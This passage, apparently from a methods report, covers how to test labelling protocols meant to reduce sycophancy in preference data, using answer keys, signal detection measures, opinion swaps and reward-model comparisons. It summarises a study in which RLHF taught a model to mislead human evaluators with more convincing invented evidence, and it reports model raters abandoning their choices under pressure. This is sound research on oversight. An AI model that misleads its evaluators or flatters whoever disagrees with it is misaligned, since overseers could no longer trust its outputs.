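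Answer keys can be verified more carefully. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, three raters trained in fact-checking judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, started from COVID-19 claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. They kept a claim only if its false version was plausible, reliable sources could settle it, its wording didn't give away the answer, and the answer was unlikely to change soon, which left 121 claims.

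The two answers in each pair should also match in length and style. Otherwise a rater who likes long or confident answers will look accurate whenever the correct answers happen to be longer or more confident. One model can write both answers to the same length and in the same tone, with the same number of citations. To check for leftover clues, the researcher can train a simple text classifier on some of the pairs and test whether it can pick out the correct answers in the rest from wording alone. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on yes-or-no questions about when using a tool makes sense. The classifier did no better than chance on situations involving tools it hadn't seen.

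Asking people is a better way to measure difficulty than relying on a model's probabilities. A separate group can judge whether each claim is true, and the researcher can then choose a range, from claims that few people get wrong to claims that most do. Items that everyone already labels correctly can't show any improvement. But picking items because the experiment's own raters did badly on them would be a mistake. Some of those failures were bad luck, so scores would rise on a second attempt even if the new protocol had no effect.

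Finally, the researcher should mix the test items into ordinary work. Raters who know they are taking a test will probably take more care than usual. They may also notice that the user is wrong half the time and become suspicious of every user. If a tenth of a rater's pairs are test items, and users are right in 80% of the others, then users are right 77% of the time overall, which is close to the usual 80%. The items should look like real prompts, with typos and irrelevant detail, or raters will spot them. If the protocol gives raters internet access, the researcher should write new items, since raters may find published ones online with the answers.

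### Answers that training has made more persuasive

A protocol that works on an assistant's current answers may fail on the ones it writes after further training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people caught a model's mistakes before and after such training. The study recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

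Before RLHF, these evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time. Their error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than chance, after the researchers trained the model against a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments. With a more general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The trained models were hardly more accurate than the original. But on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the task-specific training and 65.1% after it.

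The evaluators seem to have tried as hard as before, since they used their full three minutes in both conditions, but the arguments had become harder to see through. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, and its invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for actually being correct, it misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

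The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current assistants. No user stated an opinion, either. But the change in the arguments matters for any test of labelling. For example, a new protocol that teaches raters to look for contradictions would do well on answers from a model that often contradicts itself, but the benefit could disappear once training has removed the contradictions.

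A test set should therefore include some optimised answers, taken either from a policy already trained against a reward model or from best-of-N sampling with a large N. The researcher should optimise the agreeing and correcting answers equally and cap their length, so that a preference for polish doesn't favour either type. It makes sense to report results for the plain and optimised pairs separately. If a protocol's advantage shrinks on the optimised pairs, it may shrink further as the assistant improves.

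### Experiments with aided and unaided raters

Three recent experiments tested whether help makes people more accurate on claims with known answers. Participants judged the claims directly, not an assistant's answers to a user who had stated an opinion. The results therefore concern raters' own mistaken beliefs, not their tendency to side with a user.

Jain and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They recruited ten separate groups averaging 72 people. Nine groups each saw a different selection of an AI fact-checker's output, and one group saw none. On the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least sure, search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One chart caption gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but the detailed results fit the lower figure.)

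When the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations but not the verdict got 79.3% of ratings correct, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no harm, with 64.0% correct against 61.5%. Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict got 86% correct when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict would have looked like the best protocol on a test set where the fact-checker is nearly always right.

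In a later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. The pool of raters had more practice by then, and unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Results from new raters may not apply to experienced ones, so a company with experienced raters should test a new protocol on them. A bonus for accuracy produced no significant overall gain.

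The other two experiments tested debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite sides before a person decides. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged a claim, discussed it with AI for three rounds, and judged it again. Half of the 896 sessions used two debaters. The rest used a single AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for the truth half the time.

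*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a similar before-and-after design with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each participant saw only one debate or consultation, and about half started with a false general belief about their topic.

| Material | Help | Correct without help | Correct with help |
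|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written sentences | search results and quotations | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| AI-written sentences | two opposing AI fact-checks | 67.3% | 64.9% |
| Claims about COVID-19 | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Claims about COVID-19 | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science and technology | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science and technology | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

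In the COVID-19 experiment, 75% of initially wrong judgements became correct when a single adviser argued for the truth. But when the adviser argued for a falsehood, only 49% of people who were initially right stayed right. A labelling tool that gives one confident opinion could influence annotators in a similar way, so its average effect depends heavily on how often it is right.

The evidence for debate is less clear than it looks in the table. For the AI-written sentences, different people worked with and without help, and showing opposing fact-checks didn't improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the text because there was so much of it, and their model had no training in arguing both sides. In the debate experiments, the figures compare the same people before and after a debate. People who were guessing at first would tend to score closer to 50% if asked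 again, so some of the rise from 41.3% might have happened without a debate. A group that answered twice with no debate in between would have shown how much.

Carro and colleagues got their best results by combining judgements. When they weighted the votes of small groups by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. A company that uses models as raters can't assume that a protocol that helps people will also help models.

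### Better judgement or just more disagreement?

Suppose a researcher tests three protocols on the same questions with known answers: ordinary instructions, a guideline that tells raters to reward disagreement, and ordinary instructions plus access to sources. The results in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary instructions | "Reward disagreement" | Source lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the agreeing answer when the user was right | 90% | 80% | 92% |
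| Chose the agreeing answer when the user was wrong | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Accuracy if users are right 50% of the time | 72.5% | 75% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy if users are right 80% of the time | 83% | 78% | 88.6% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.41 | 1.37 | 2.08 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.58 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The guideline raises accuracy by 2.5 points on an even mix of items, but it also makes raters less willing to agree with any user, including those who are right. If users are right 80% of the time, the guideline lowers accuracy from 83% to 78%, which is below the 80% a rater would get by agreeing with every user without reading the answers.

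Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that a rater forms an impression of how likely the user is to be right, and chooses the agreeing answer if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how far apart the impressions are when users are right and when they are wrong. The criterion, c, measures how strong an impression the rater needs before agreeing. If H is the rate of agreeing with users who are right, and F is the rate of agreeing with users who are wrong, then

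$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Under ordinary instructions, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is 1.41. A lower c means that raters agree more readily, and a d′ of zero means that they can't tell right users from wrong ones at all.

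The guideline moves c from −0.58 to −0.16 but leaves d′ almost unchanged, so raters disagree more without judging any better. Source lookup raises d′ to 2.08, and accuracy improves with either mix of users. With 726 labels per protocol, the number calculated earlier for detecting a 10-point rise in accuracy, the standard error of a difference in d′ would be about 0.2. That is probably small enough to detect the gain from source lookup, but too large to distinguish d′ values of 1.41 and 1.37.

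Whether a change in the criterion helps depends on how often users are right. In this example, the guideline improves accuracy only if users are right less than 60% of the time. More generally, if users are right with probability p, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

$$c^* = -\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.8 and d′ = 1.41, this is about −0.98, so raters under the ordinary instructions already agree with users a little less than they should. The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a company might reasonably care more about endorsements of false beliefs, some of which are dangerous. With users right 80% of the time, the guideline would be worth adopting if endorsing a false belief were more than about 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a true one. How to weigh the two mistakes is for the company to decide openly, before it sees the results.

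Some evidence suggests that instructions work mainly by shifting the criterion, although it comes from language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under many different system prompts. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts affected how well the models told safe requests from unsafe ones much less, and less consistently. Clearer instructions also made models refuse more, without reliably making them better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

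d′ and the criterion don't perfectly separate judgement from response bias. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that manipulated models' response bias. In the 14 comparisons where no results were stuck near the top or bottom of the scale, the criterion shifted reliably every time, but d′ also shifted reliably in three. A small change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that a guideline has changed raters' judgement. Human raters might also respond differently from models, for instance if an instruction to challenge the user makes them think harder.

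Models or raters with similar accuracy can make very different errors. Dong and colleagues compared two models on a benchmark about when to use a tool. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. But one model rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. When Dong and colleagues shifted only the criterion, meaning how readily a model acts, accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in models that had been too ready. A guideline that encourages disagreement could similarly make one company's raters more accurate and another's less accurate.

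If raters agree with the user on all 50 true-belief items, z is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of agreements and 1 to the number of items, which gives 50.5 out of 51, or 99%. The value of c depends on the test items, so comparing it between protocols is valid only when they are tested on the same items.

Pooling labels from raters with different criteria can also mislead the researcher. If two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one is very willing to agree (c = −1) and the other very reluctant (c = 1), their pooled labels give a d′ of only about 1.3. A new protocol that made their criteria the same would raise the pooled d′ to 2 without making either rater better at telling right users from wrong ones. The researcher can avoid this by estimating a separate criterion for each rater in a regression.

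When every claim has two prompts, d′ and c can also help identify the source of agreement bias. A rater who favours the user's side agrees more often with users whether they are right or wrong, which lowers c. A rater who believes in the 24-hour rule prefers the answer that endorses it whichever user is asking, so she gets both versions wrong, which lowers d′. If a protocol raises d′, raters may know more or may just be paying more attention.

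### Questions without an answer key

Many conversations in which sycophancy matters involve questions with no known answer. A user might ask whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister, or say that her novel is ready for publishers. Jain and colleagues point out that researchers may lack a good way to get reliable labels for questions about moral reasoning. The same goes for the contested claims discussed earlier.

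One substitute for a known answer is a community's verdict. *SyPS* (2026), which measures how a model's sycophancy changes with the wording of a prompt, uses posts from people a forum had judged to be in the wrong and treats siding with the posters as a clear fault. For more open-ended questions, it cautions that a high rate of moral affirmation may need case-by-case interpretation. Even a clear verdict is only the opinion of forum members who heard one side of the story. A protocol that made raters agree with the forum more often might only have made their values more like its members'.

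A researcher can sometimes test a factual part of a personal question. Suppose a user says he stopped taking antibiotics because he felt better, and asks whether his wife was wrong to be annoyed. Whether feeling better is a good reason to stop has a known answer, even if the question about his wife doesn't. Such questions are more like real conversations than misconceptions presented on their own, and they tempt raters more to be kind. They still don't cover disagreements that are entirely about values or taste.

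This gap could favour some protocols unfairly. Source lookup should do well on a test made up of factual claims, but it won't help a rater judge whether a user's novel is good. If a company's users often make claims about themselves, as in Community Alignment, a protocol could score very well on known-answer items and change little in much of the company's data.

Jain and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve, it will become harder to find experts who can provide a trustworthy answer key for difficult questions. A test set limited to claims that people can easily verify would then provide little evidence of how accurate labels are on the questions where raters most need help.

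## Changing the user's stated opinion and recording the rater's own

The stated-opinion shift measures how much a user's opinion sways raters, even on questions that have no answer key. The researcher also needs to know the raters' own opinions, because a protocol can stop raters from favouring the user's opinion and still leave them favouring their own.

### Swapping the opinion

The researcher can reuse the paired prompts from the accuracy test, in which one user thinks you have to wait 24 hours and the other thinks you can report the person straight away. A third prompt just asks how long you have to wait. Each rater sees one of the three, picked at random, followed by the same two answers. The stated-opinion shift is

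$$P(\text{choose "wait"} \mid \text{user says wait}) - P(\text{choose "wait"} \mid \text{user says don't wait}).$$

If 64% of raters choose the waiting answer after the first prompt and 44% after the second, the shift is 20 percentage points. The third prompt states no opinion, so it provides a baseline. If 54% choose the waiting answer after the third prompt, each opinion shifts the result by 10 points. If only 45% do, the opinion in favor of the rule shifts the result by 19 points and the opinion against it by only 1.

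The same rater can see different versions for different questions. With 60 questions, each rater might get 20 where the user states an opinion on one side, 20 where the user takes the other side and 20 where the user states no opinion. Because every rater judges questions of all three kinds, the comparison avoids much of the noise from differences between raters.

The answers have to make sense after all three prompts, so they can't open with "You're right that…" or "Actually, that's a myth". This probably makes the measured shift smaller than the shift in ordinary annotation, where sycophantic answers often include praise.

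To detect that a new protocol halves a 20-point shift, the researcher needs about 760 labels for each of the two opinions under each protocol, or 3,040 in all, before any allowance for repeated labels from the same rater. Detecting a ten-point rise in accuracy takes only 744 labels in all on the same basis. Comparing shifts takes about four times as many because the researcher is comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error.

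### When raters ought to follow the user

The test needs no answer key because the user's opinion doesn't change the facts. The police rules are the same for both users, so a rater who cares only about correctness should choose the same answer each time. The test also works for some questions that nobody can settle. A short story is equally good whether the user says it is ready to publish or says it isn't. Raters who prefer a flattering review when the writer is confident and a critical one when the writer is doubtful are responding to the writer's opinion.

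But sometimes the better answer depends on what the user says. If she asks for a poem that rhymes, raters should prefer the one that rhymes, and a shift of nearly 100 points would show that they are rating well. If she opposes the death penalty and wants help with a speech, the answer that argues her side serves her better. But if she asks whether the death penalty deters murder, her opposition to it shouldn't matter. Before collecting labels, the researcher should sort the items by whether what the user says should affect which answer is better.

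Opinions about facts are harder to classify because they can be evidence, as the police dispatcher's was. If users are usually right, a rater who knows nothing about waiting periods does best to side with every user, which produces a shift of 100 points even if the rater has no wish to please. A shift is therefore better evidence of bias among raters who are already sure of the answer, so it makes sense to report their shift separately. Another option is to tell raters that a coin toss decided the user's opinion. That removes the opinion's value as evidence, but raters may find it so odd that they stop behaving normally.

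### What hiding the opinion leaves behind

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of raters believe in the 24-hour rule. When no opinion is visible, believers choose the waiting answer 70% of the time and other raters choose it 30% of the time, so it is chosen 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% of the time overall. When the user's opinion is visible, every rater becomes ten percentage points more likely to choose the answer that agrees with it.

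| Choose the waiting answer | User says wait | User says don't wait | No opinion visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who believe in the rule (60%) | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Other raters (40%) | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| All raters | 64% | 44% | 54% |

Under a protocol that hides the opinion, all raters are in the last column. The stated-opinion shift is then zero by construction, since every rater sees the same page whatever the user thinks. Raters still choose the wrong answer 54% of the time, and the own-belief effect is still present, because believers choose that answer 40 points more often than other raters do. A researcher who measured only the shift would report that the protocol had removed a 20-point bias and would not detect the own-belief effect.

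Hiding the user's opinion from raters can make labels more or less accurate, depending on what users believe. If every user who asks believes in the rule, hiding their opinions raises accuracy from 36% to 46%. But if 80% of users know that the rule is a myth, it lowers accuracy from 52% to 46%.

Both measures would stay the same if believers in an outside pool were still 40 points more likely than other raters to choose the waiting answer. But the pool's labels could be more accurate if fewer of its raters held the belief. So the researcher should report how many raters hold the belief, as well as how strongly it affects their choices.

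### Asking raters what they believe

If a rater is asked whether you must wait 24 hours before she has compared the two answers, she may look it up or guess what the study is about. If she is asked afterwards, the answer that explains the facts may already have changed her mind. Choosing an answer may also affect what people say they believe. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted their voting intentions.

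A better plan is to survey raters several days before the labelling, mixing the relevant claims with many unrelated ones. Raters mark each claim as true, false or unsure, and rate their confidence. A randomly chosen group skips the survey. If this group later gives different labels from everyone else, the survey probably influenced the raters who took it.

The survey should also be short. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) put several questionnaires before a fact-checking task. Of the 2,742 people who took part, 75% gave up, nearly all by the first statement. The abandonment rate was 18% higher than in an earlier version with two fewer questionnaires. If people with firm opinions are more or less willing to stay than others, the remaining raters no longer represent the pool.

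The early survey is especially important for a protocol that gives raters sources, because sources can change beliefs. In the example above, suppose that sources convince half of the believers that the rule is a myth. Raters who believed the rule when surveyed now choose the waiting answer 50% of the time, against 30% for the others, so the own-belief effect has fallen from 40 points to 20. If the researcher had asked about beliefs only after the labelling, the remaining believers would still choose the waiting answer 70% of the time and everyone else 30%. The effect would still appear to be 40 points, even though the waiting answer's overall share had fallen from 54% to 42%.

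Existing preference datasets are little help here. According to *BA-DPO* (2026), few public ones identify their raters. One exception is MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements from 227 raters after ties are removed. Researchers can use rater identities to link each rater's labels, but not to find out what the rater believed about each question.

### A regression for the three influences

A regression can estimate the effects of the user's opinion, the rater's belief and correctness together. For each pair, the researcher picks one of the answers at random and calls it X. If P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that rater i chooses X on item j, then

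$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_U U_{ij} + \beta_B B_{ij} + \beta_C C_j + w_i U_{ij} + v_j$$

U<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the user's stated opinion supports X, −1 if it supports the other answer, and 0 if the user gives no opinion. B<sub>ij</sub> is the rater's own belief, coded the same way, with 0 for raters who are unsure. C<sub>j</sub> is 1 if X is correct and −1 if the other answer is correct. w<sub>i</sub> allows some raters to follow users more than others, and v<sub>j</sub> covers anything else that makes X attractive, such as better writing.

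In the invented example, β<sub>U</sub> is about 0.5 and β<sub>B</sub> is about 0.9, so raters' own beliefs matter nearly twice as much as the user's opinion. β<sub>C</sub> measures how much raters favour the correct answer beyond what their earlier beliefs would predict, perhaps because the answer's explanation convinces them. Estimating β<sub>C</sub> takes many items, and the researcher leaves it out for questions with no known answer.

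To compare protocols, the researcher lets each of the three effects differ between them. An instruction to reward honest disagreement should bring β<sub>U</sub> closer to zero. Access to sources should raise β<sub>C</sub>, and it should reduce β<sub>B</sub> as long as the survey came first.

The estimate for the user's opinion is more trustworthy because the researcher assigned the opinions at random, but not the raters' beliefs. People who believe in the 24-hour rule may also be less careful readers, and β<sub>B</sub> would then include the effect of carelessness. To avoid this problem, the researcher can find raters who hold a misconception and, a week before they label, have a random half of them read a short article that corrects it as part of an apparently unrelated task. Any difference beyond chance between the two halves' labels would then come from the article.

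Survey mistakes make raters' own beliefs look less important than they are. If 10% of raters tick the wrong box, the 40-point effect in the example shrinks to about 32 points. Some of the missing effect may then be included in the regression's estimate for correctness, since people who know the truth also tend to choose the correct answer.

### What crowdsourcing studies found about workers' opinions

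Researchers who pay people online to label text have studied for years how workers' own beliefs affect their labels, though mostly on tasks other than choosing between an assistant's answers. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2018) proposed one design in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Workers follow written guidelines about wording to label statements on ten controversial topics as "biased" or "neutral", with two statements on each side of each topic. Only after labeling the statements do they rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement with a central claim such as "Abortion should be legal". The researchers predicted that workers would be more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it.

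Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju later ran an experiment on this kind of task, published as *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019). According to the summary in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023), workers with strong opinions gave biased labels even if they were experienced. The experiment also tested three remedies: reminding workers that their opinions might bias them, giving them personalised nudges, and asking them to label as they thought most other workers would. The last, called social projection, made the labels more consistent.

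Social projection could make labels less accurate on factual questions, because a rater who knows that the 24-hour rule is a myth, but correctly guesses that most others believe it, will choose the wrong answer.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 109 workers judged whether tweets were misogynistic hate speech. Workers' politics and their scores on a test of sexist attitudes both significantly affected how often they matched the experts' labels. The researchers caution that expert labels on hate speech aren't ground truth, so part of the effect may be genuine disagreement about what counts as hateful. They also describe earlier work by Sap and colleagues, which found that people with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic but more likely to call African American English toxic. These effects run in opposite directions, so averaging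 over all the items could have hidden both. The regression above avoids this by recording which answer each rater's belief supports.

Clearer items and better workers may reduce the problem. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked people to judge what stance search results took on debated questions, such as whether zoos should exist. In the first round, with 109 workers, people who supported a position tended to see more support for it in the results (a correlation of 0.27). For the second round, the researchers dropped ambiguous results and recruited workers with better track records. The correlation fell to −0.07, and agreement between workers rose from 0.21 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

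With only 56 workers in the second round, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2. The researchers changed both the items and the workers, so we can't tell which change helped. They suspected that ambiguity mattered, because workers had mostly agreed about results that took a clear stance. If they are right, raters' beliefs should matter most on pairs where the better answer is hard to identify, and a test of only easy pairs would underestimate the effect.

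### Judging whether claims are true

Fact-checking is closer to what a rater does with a user's false belief. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) found that non-experts' verdicts often match those of experts. But non-experts also make systematic errors. In a preregistered study, Draws and colleagues had 302 workers judge statements by American and Australian politicians that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. On average, workers rated the statements 0.33 points truer than the fact-checkers did, on a scale where the largest possible error was 2. They overestimated more when they liked the politician, with a correlation of 0.25.

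That correlation explains only about 6% of the variation in errors, but it suggests that feelings about a speaker can affect judgements of fact. A rater who likes a user might make the same mistake.

The evidence on whether workers favoured their own party's statements is less clear. The study found no significant effect (p = 0.112), although an earlier dataset had shown a slight trend in that direction, especially among Republicans. Draws and colleagues also cite La Barbera and colleagues, who identified political background as the main bias in such judgements. Party membership is a crude measure, since a Democrat can doubt a claim by a Democratic senator. Asking raters for their own opinion of each claim should give a clearer result.

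In the earlier dataset, workers judged statements from other parties more accurately than those from their own. They tended to believe too many statements, and their scepticism toward other parties partly corrected for this. Raters' own beliefs can therefore improve some labels, so a smaller own-belief effect is not always better.

Mixing raters with different views might also help. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) had workers decide whether social media posts were political and combined their verdicts in several ways. The methods that accounted for workers' differing perspectives performed best, though the researchers call their evidence on bias preliminary. Balancing raters' views has a limited effect on a factual question. With equal numbers of believers and non-believers in the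 invented example, the waiting answer gets 50% of the choices instead of 54%, so the labels favour neither answer.

### Evidence from people who judge AI answers

No published experiment appears to have changed only the user's stated opinion and measured how human raters choose between two fixed answers. How much the stated opinion shifts human raters' choices, with or without a new protocol, is therefore unknown.

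*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports a related experiment that varied the AI's side of the conversation instead. In it, 1,000 people talked to assistants that researchers had prompted to hold particular opinions. People found an assistant more trustworthy and more competent when it shared their opinions, but a matching personality made little or no difference. This is good evidence that people's own views affect how they judge an AI system, though hired raters may react less strongly because they read somebody else's conversation rather than talking to the assistant themselves.

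*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) is closer to ordinary labelling. It used paid raters to evaluate answers after altering features such as length, jargon and sycophancy. This shows how raters respond to a more sycophantic answer, but not whether they would choose differently if the user had held the opposite view. The raters also had to write a detailed justification for each choice. If raters can explain their choices, it might seem enough to ask them whether the user's opinion influenced them.

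Wu's experiment suggests that such explanations are unreliable. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of their choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked them to justify it. But for four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, the person didn't object. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

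One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice or were too vague to fit either answer. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some only in a questionnaire at the end, so a few may have noticed a swap at the time without saying so.

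The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random. Participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their justifications, and people can have a good reason for choosing one of two similar texts and later forget which one they chose. Repeating the comparison tests stability more directly, and in the small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* people chose the same side about two-thirds of the time. Wu's results do suggest that asking raters for their reasons can't replace the opinion swap, which detects the influence of the user's opinion whether or not raters are aware of it.

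### Models as raters

Companies that use language models as raters can run the opinion swap much more cheaply. The same model can label all three versions of a question in separate sessions, without remembering the others, so differences between raters don't affect the comparison. The researcher can also ask for the model's own belief in a separate session to avoid priming it. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes a similar test that examines whether naming a political party changes how models label political statements.

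Wu tested what happens when someone disputes a model's choice. Fifteen models from eight providers each chose between two answers for 200 pairs and gave their reasons. In one condition, the next message calmly thanked the model for picking the answer it had actually rejected. Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Here the models usually gave in, with a median rate of 91.4%. (That figure covers 13 models, because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the first two.)

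So most of these models could identify what they had chosen, but abandoned that choice when someone disagreed. Some relied heavily on their written reasons to keep track of their choices. When DeepSeek-R1 recorded only its choice, it accepted the false description 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5% when it also recorded its reasons.

In this experiment, unlike the opinion swap, the pressure came from the person running the evaluation, after the model had chosen. A user's opinion inside the conversation being rated might have much less influence. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a company that uses models as raters should keep its staff's views out of the rating prompt, and shouldn't treat a label as more considered because the model changed it when challenged.

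## Training a reward model on each set of labels

A protocol that improves labels is useful only if it also improves the reward model trained on them. To test this, the researcher trains one reward model on labels from the new protocol and another on labels from the control protocol, then compares how they score the same answers. A few published experiments have measured how a change in labelling affects the reward model, but none tested a protocol designed to reduce agreement bias.

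### Keeping everything but the labels the same

Both reward models should train on the same pairs, with the same number of labels for each pair, and start from the same base model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models had different strengths depending on the model they were built from, even within one model family. Yang and colleagues found that most of an assistant's sycophancy may already be present before preference training, so two different starting models could also score agreement with the user differently, regardless of the labels.

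Training settings can also bias the comparison. The usual advice is to train a reward model for only one pass over the data, but Malik and colleagues found that more passes can help. If a researcher chooses the number of passes that works best for the control labels and uses it for both sets, the comparison favours the control. It is fairer to fix the settings in advance or to tune them with equal effort for each set.

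The text surrounding the conversation should also be identical. Sharma and colleagues made a "non-sycophantic" version of a reward model without collecting new labels. They added an exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them.

Using the same amount of data can mean using the same number of labels or spending the same budget. Suppose that looking up sources triples the time each label takes, so a budget that pays for 30,000 ordinary labels pays for only 10,000 checked ones. Comparing reward models trained on 10,000 labels of each kind shows whether the checked labels are better. To decide which kind to buy, the company should compare a model trained on the 10,000 checked labels with one trained on all 30,000 ordinary labels, since the larger set may train a better model even if its labels are less accurate.

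Several hundred labels per group are enough to compare accuracy but probably too few to train a good reward model from scratch. Researchers can instead make two copies of an existing reward model and continue training each copy on one set of labels. Both copies then start with any biases the original had. But a few hundred labels may barely change either copy, so a small difference between them would be weak evidence about the protocols.

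Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the training pairs, so the researcher should repeat it several times for each set of labels, using a different random seed for each run. If the main result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two protocols is 4.2 points with one run per protocol and 1.9 points with five.

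Those repeats don't account for chance differences between the raters in each group. If the new protocol's group includes several unusually well-informed people, every run will benefit from them. The researcher can estimate how much the results depend on who was in each group by drawing raters at random from each group, with some people drawn more than once and others left out, retraining on their labels, and repeating this perhaps 20 times. This requires a lot of training runs, but the model can be small.

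### Why held-out labels are a poor test

Testing each reward model on labels held out from its own set can rank the protocols in the wrong order. This is the easiest way to check a reward model, but the held-out labels contain the same raters' biases as the training labels, so the model gets credit for reproducing them.

Suppose that for every false-belief item, raters choose the answer that endorses the false belief 80% of the time under the old protocol and 40% under the new one. If a reward model trained on each set of labels learns the majority choice, it will match 80% of the held-out labels under the old protocol and 60% under the new one. The old protocol scores much higher, even though its reward model favours the false belief on every item and the new protocol's reward model never does.

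Collecting the held-out labels from new raters doesn't necessarily help, because those raters may share the first group's biases. The researcher can learn a little more by testing each reward model on both protocols' held-out labels. If both models do about equally well on both sets, they have probably learned much the same thing, but if they don't, the researcher still can't tell which is right.

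The main test should therefore use known-answer items that neither group labelled. Some can be new wordings of misconceptions from the training pairs, and others should be about unrelated subjects. A reward model trained on labels about the 24-hour rule may learn that the rule is false, which helps only with questions about missing people. If it also scores corrections higher on questions about sleepwalking or antibiotics, it has learned something more general from the labels.

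Existing benchmarks cover part of this. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, 475 of which test factual accuracy. For each of these, the reward model scores one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and passes if the accurate one gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and the best reward models they tested reached about 85%. They used questions with right and wrong answers rather than human preferences, because preferences are partly subjective. But the test isn't built around users who state mistaken beliefs, so a reward model could score well and still favour a wrong answer when a user suggests it.

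Published sycophancy tests need checking before use. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), researchers checked the answers to 144 trivia questions from one such test against web sources and confirmed 129. The other 15 answers aren't necessarily wrong, but the researchers left them out when calculating errors. They checked the answers before running any models, so the results couldn't influence which questions they kept.

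### Measuring the reward gap

For each prompt, the researcher collects several answers that agree with the user and several that correct the user, and has both reward models score all of them. The reward gap for prompt x is

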